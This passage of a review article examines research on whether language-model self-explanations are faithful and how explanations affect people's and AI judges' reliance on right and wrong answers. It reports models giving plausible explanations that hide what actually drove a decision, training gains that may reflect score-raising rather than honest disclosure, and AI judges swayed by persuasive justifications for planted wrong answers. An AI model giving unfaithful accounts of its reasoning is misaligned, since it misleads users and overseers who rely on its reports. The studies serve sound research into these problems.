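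The second requirement is needed because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, a model that repeats the entire question every time would get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether explanations mention influential words. Cheah and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between an inserted word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it, which is zero for a model that always mentions the word or never does.

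They compared two kinds of training. In the first, the models learned from labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between the answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for the Llama model, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for the Qwen model. But the models still failed to mention the inserted words when they explained their decisions in ordinary sentences.

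The second kind was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes explanations and is rewarded for mentioning an inserted word that influenced its answer or leaving out one that didn't. This raised the correlation for ordinary explanations to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If half the inserted words are influential and both kinds of error are equally common, the explanations were right about whether the word had influenced the answer roughly 77% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

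These large gains may overstate what the models learned. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential words before training and did not update the labels. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have drifted towards the labels, which would raise the score without making disclosure more honest. Training on inserted words also helped only a little with hints about what the user believed (a correlation of 0.18 for Llama), and Qwen did not show even that small effect. A model that has learned to mention an inserted word such as "secretly" won't necessarily mention other influences, such as a patient's appointment date.

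The explanations also became shorter, especially when the inserted word had no influence. Cheah and colleagues see this as a possible drawback, since people may need more context. They did not measure plausibility, so their experiment can't show whether greater faithfulness made the explanations less plausible.

Other attempts have failed. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its decision depended on its written reasoning, and found no measurable gain in faithfulness over rewarding accuracy alone. A model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content. Results also varied more between runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards, so any result from a single training run, including a successful one, should be treated with caution.

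### Explanations that people can act on

Since faithfulness is hard to achieve and measure, some researchers want to judge self-explanations by something else. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They propose judging them by "actionability", which is whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action.

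Researchers have suggested three uses for language models that generate explanations. A model could translate the output of a faithful but technical explanation method into plain language. It could also give a decision-maker arguments to weigh. Finally, several models could argue for different views while people make the decision. To test the second use, researchers would compare decisions made with and without the explanations, measuring accuracy, time taken and how often people wrongly overrule the AI.

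Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability adds to faithfulness without replacing it. Yet they also say that self-explanations should be treated as arguments, not as faithful accounts of how a model reasoned. They argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, whose answers can change between identical runs or when someone removes a comma. If safe action requires faithfulness and nobody can test for it properly, it is unclear which self-explanations anyone could safely act on.

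The first claim is too strong. The imaginary system that highlights sensible words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong gives unfaithful explanations, but people could still act on them successfully. An argument can also be sound regardless of what produced it. If a model generates a warning that a patient's drug interacts with grapefruit juice, the doctor can look this up and act on it without knowing why the model generated it.

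But people can go wrong when they treat a model's output as both an argument and a prediction. In the epilepsy case, a doctor might check the claim about blood counts, find it weak but reasonable, and then give extra weight to the fact that a model trained on thousands of records had predicted epilepsy. Whether the prediction deserves that weight depends on what the model used. It used the appointment date, so its prediction gave the argument no independent support.

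Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a good solution to this, in which the model sets out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. Because there is then no prediction to explain, faithfulness no longer matters, only whether the evidence is true and whether the model has left out anything important. Omissions are harder to check for, because a model that is biased towards epilepsy by the date may still select the facts that favour that diagnosis. Using several models would help only if they didn't share that bias.

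Treating a model's explanation as one more argument to weigh doesn't work when the model has already made the decision. Someone refused a loan by a model, for example, needs the real reason to contest the refusal. Herrewijnen and colleagues want self-explanations to help developers, regulators and the people affected audit and contest automated decisions, though they add that self-explanations alone would not be enough in high-stakes cases.

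## Experiments on readers of language-model explanations

If people are to treat a model's explanation as an argument, it should convince them more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Several research groups have tested whether explanations do this by showing people both right and wrong answers from language models and varying the accompanying explanations.

### Hard problems with half the answers wrong

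In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, so that most could follow the problems but not solve them and would have to depend on the explanations. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, judged whether each was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

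There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one of these:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text R1 generated before it answered
- a summary of that trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided explanation by a third model, DeepSeek V3, of why the answer was correct
- arguments by DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
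|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanation and the fewest with arguments on both sides. With the two-sided explanation, the share of wrong answers they accepted was 7 percentage points lower than with no explanation and 11 points lower than with the one-sided one. Both differences are smaller than the margin of error. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the margin on the difference between two groups would be about 14 points even if every judgement were independent. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results.

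The larger changes were in how often people accepted right answers, which was about 14 percentage points higher with a one-sided explanation or a reasoning trace than with the answer alone. These differences only just exceed the margin of error, and they may not be reliable because each person made several judgements, which are not fully independent.

Palod and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions in their abstract. They call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say that only the two-sided explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Those who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the pattern that Palod and colleagues credit to the two-sided explanation alone. People's judgements were least accurate with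 no explanation (53.8%) and most accurate with either the trace or the two-sided explanation (60.4%).

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, this share was highest with no explanation (47.3%), compared with 43.9% with the one-sided explanation and 41.9% with the trace.

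### A lower bar for accepting answers

An explanation can make people accept more right answers either by helping them recognise those answers or by making them less demanding. If they are only less demanding, they will accept more wrong answers too. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that someone rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers they reject, then

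$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(R_w) + z(R_r)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower $c$ means they are readier to accept any answer.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied this to AI judges, models that developers use to grade other models' answers. They gave 14 judges questions about images, including charts and medical scans, each with an answer to grade. They kept the answers the same and changed only the explanations.

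Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones on average. With an ordinary justification, those figures fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. Calculated from these averages, $d'$ barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.61, while $c$ fell from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges accepted answers more readily but did not become clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion by analysing each judge separately.

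The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because they also accepted more right answers, which made up for most of the extra errors. They responded to apparent support for the particular answer rather than to added text in general. Vague explanations that mentioned nothing specific made them slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter.

The judges accepted more wrong answers when given persuasive explanations, even on questions they could answer themselves. On one set of easy questions, they were right 93.2% of the time when they answered directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers that Cai and colleagues had planted, but only 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them. Judges told to solve the question first, or to be conservative, rejected more wrong answers on average, though not for every model.

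The same formulas give different results for the people in the exam experiment. Their $d'$ was 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.39 with the summary, 0.44 with the one-sided explanation, 0.54 with the two-sided explanation and 0.57 with the trace. Every kind of explanation improved on the answer alone by this measure, but there were too few judgements for any of the improvements to be reliable. The one-sided explanation and the trace also made people readier to accept answers ($c$ fell from −0.18 to about −0.4), whereas the two-sided explanation did not. The best case for the two-sided explanation is therefore that it may have helped people without making them readier to accept answers.

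### More persuasive wording

If convincing explanations are dangerous, making them more persuasive should make people's decisions worse. Marusich and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o's predictions of whether a pupil would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. For each task, 40 people saw only the predictions, and three other groups of 40 also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, one style per group. Each person made 20 decisions.

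The researchers preregistered predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, reduce accuracy, and make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. They detected no difference in accuracy between the explanation styles (p = 0.44), and found no evidence that the explanations much affected how well confidence tracked accuracy. People did follow the AI more often, but only the neutral explanations differed significantly from the prediction alone, and the effect tapered off with the most persuasive ones. Those contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which people may have found unconvincing.

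Cai and colleagues found something similar when they tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, on AI judges. On average, the techniques were no more effective than a plain justification. The amount of rhetoric a technique added did not correlate with how many wrong answers it led the judges to accept. Persuasive style is evidently different from plausibility, and a calm, sensible reason may be more convincing than forceful rhetoric.

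In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. When there are only two options, people decide correctly if they follow a right prediction or reject a wrong one. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of accuracy and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, a net gain of 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a gain.

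If half the AI's answers are wrong, as in the exam experiment, the gain and the loss from greater reliance cancel out. Researchers often include many more wrong answers than a good model would give, so their experiments can make greater reliance look less useful than it would be in practice.

### Feeling able to understand a model

Explanations seem to affect how well people think they understand a model more than how well they actually understand it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a changed version, such as whether it could outrun a sports car. They did this both with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

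With the explanations, readers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their accuracy rose on five of the seven kinds of changed question, stayed the same on one and fell on another, although Hong and Roth say in their abstract that explanations consistently improved predictions by both people and models. Some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the same question twice, since no group took a second look without an explanation.

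The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also answered the changed question, but often it didn't, and a vivid detail could then mislead people. For example, one volunteer noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

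Two language models also made the same kind of prediction. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The models could decline to guess, which may have lowered their scores without explanations. But even on the questions that people had answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The earlier finding that self-explanations help other models predict a model's behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of how much they help people.

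Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar gap with visual puzzles. Twenty-seven students chose the missing picture in a pattern. They could change their choice after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing a written explanation or a heatmap.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
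| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

In the exam experiment, Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes to 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet DeepSeek V3 generated the one-sided explanations from only the problem and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 had reached it. The trace may not be faithful either, but R1 at least generated it while working toward the answer.

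People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

### Arguments on both sides

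The exam experiment gives weak support to the suggestion by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models should argue both sides and leave the decision to a person. But a model told to argue against a correct answer has to produce objections, and these may sound as reasonable as valid ones. In one of the experiment's examples, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who couldn't do the calculation couldn't tell whether R1 had made them.

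Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested arguments on questions that people can judge for themselves. They took the right answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. People rated how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading an argument by GPT-4o for it, one against it, or both. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument against "bedroom", the right answer, was that people often share bedrooms.

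The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The table averages their results for the two sets of questions.

| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for an answer made it seem more likely when it was wrong but, surprisingly, less likely when it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is no more than plausible. Arguments against an answer reduced its perceived likelihood most when it was right.

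The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers was wider when people saw both arguments than when they saw one, but still about a third smaller than when they saw none. Different people gave the ratings without arguments, which might explain some of this last difference, but it is large and appeared in both sets of questions.

These results may conflict with the exam experiment because the participants differed in their ability to judge answers. Palta and colleagues' raters could already tell right answers from wrong ones, so doubts about both could only make the difference less clear, whereas most people in the exam experiment could hardly tell them apart beforehand. When participants in the exam experiment said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged R1's answer correctly 80.0% of the time if they saw it alone, but 61.5% of the time if they also saw arguments on both sides.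 This comparison probably rests on few judgements, because Palod and colleagues chose people who would seldom know the answer, but it suggests that arguments on both sides could be a poor default for experts.

### Explanations that people can check

The result most favorable to explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 got six of them right. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by copying every answer. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, better than ChatGPT-5.

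Students who saw explanations answered more accurately whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, they chose its answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students without explanations. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. They also rated the explanations highly for clarity and trust, so the explanations were both convincing and useful.

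A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument. A student who follows the explanation may find the step that fails, whereas someone who doesn't know enough chemistry can follow a wrong explanation to the end without noticing the error. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the questions and explanations were both in words, unlike the explanations of visual puzzles. But the two tasks also used different models, and each group had only 20 students. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so being able to check an argument can't fully explain the result. Even with ChatGPT-5's explanations, students left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

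Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that links to sources can help people decide whether to rely on an answer they lack the knowledge to check. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, and made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

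People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Such contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers. A contradiction makes an explanation less plausible, but it is also a useful warning to the reader. Training that made explanations more plausible by removing contradictions, without correcting the answers, would remove that warning.

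Access to the evidence may make explanations less risky. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. People could open the two passages the AI had drawn on, and they consistently called these more useful than the explanations. They used the passages less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or wrong. Sun, a co-author, reports that explanations did not increase reliance on wrong verdicts, and that people often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The passages were one click away, and 64% of people opened both for every claim, but people may not do this in ordinary use.

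### What the experiments leave mixed together

None of these experiments isolates the effect of plausibility from that of faithfulness. Each changed something else along with how convincing the explanations were.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Presence, type and balance of explanations | Length, and which model wrote them |
| Marusich and colleagues | Presence and persuasiveness | Exaggerated language, and possibly the reasons given |
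| Hong and Roth | Presence | People considered each question a second time |
| Palta and colleagues | Direction and balance of arguments | Different people gave the ratings without arguments |
| Cai and colleagues | Presence, style and relevance | The information available about each answer |

Adding an explanation gives readers both new information and a reason to be convinced, so either could change their decisions. Making an explanation more persuasive may also change which facts it mentions, and adding a counterargument makes it both longer and less one-sided. None of the five studies measured how faithful the explanations were. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, the arguments had no decision to be faithful to, because GPT-4o argued for and against answers it had not chosen.

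A better experiment could use two models that label the same film reviews identically, mistakes included, but for different reasons. One would rely on words of praise such as "superb" and the other on the name "Cannes". Researchers could then pair each model with an explanation that cites the words of praise and with one that cites "Cannes".

| | Explanation cites "superb" | Explanation cites "Cannes" |
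|---|---|---|
| Model relies on words of praise | Plausible and faithful | Neither |
| Model relies on "Cannes" | Plausible but not faithful | Faithful but not plausible |

If readers accepted more labels when the explanation cited the word "superb", the cause would be the explanation's plausibility. Its faithfulness could not affect how many labels they accepted, because they would see the same label and explanation whichever model had produced them. Faithfulness would matter when they predicted how the model would label another review, such as a hostile one from Cannes. Most of these experiments asked people only whether a given answer was right, so they can't show what people lose when an explanation is unfaithful.
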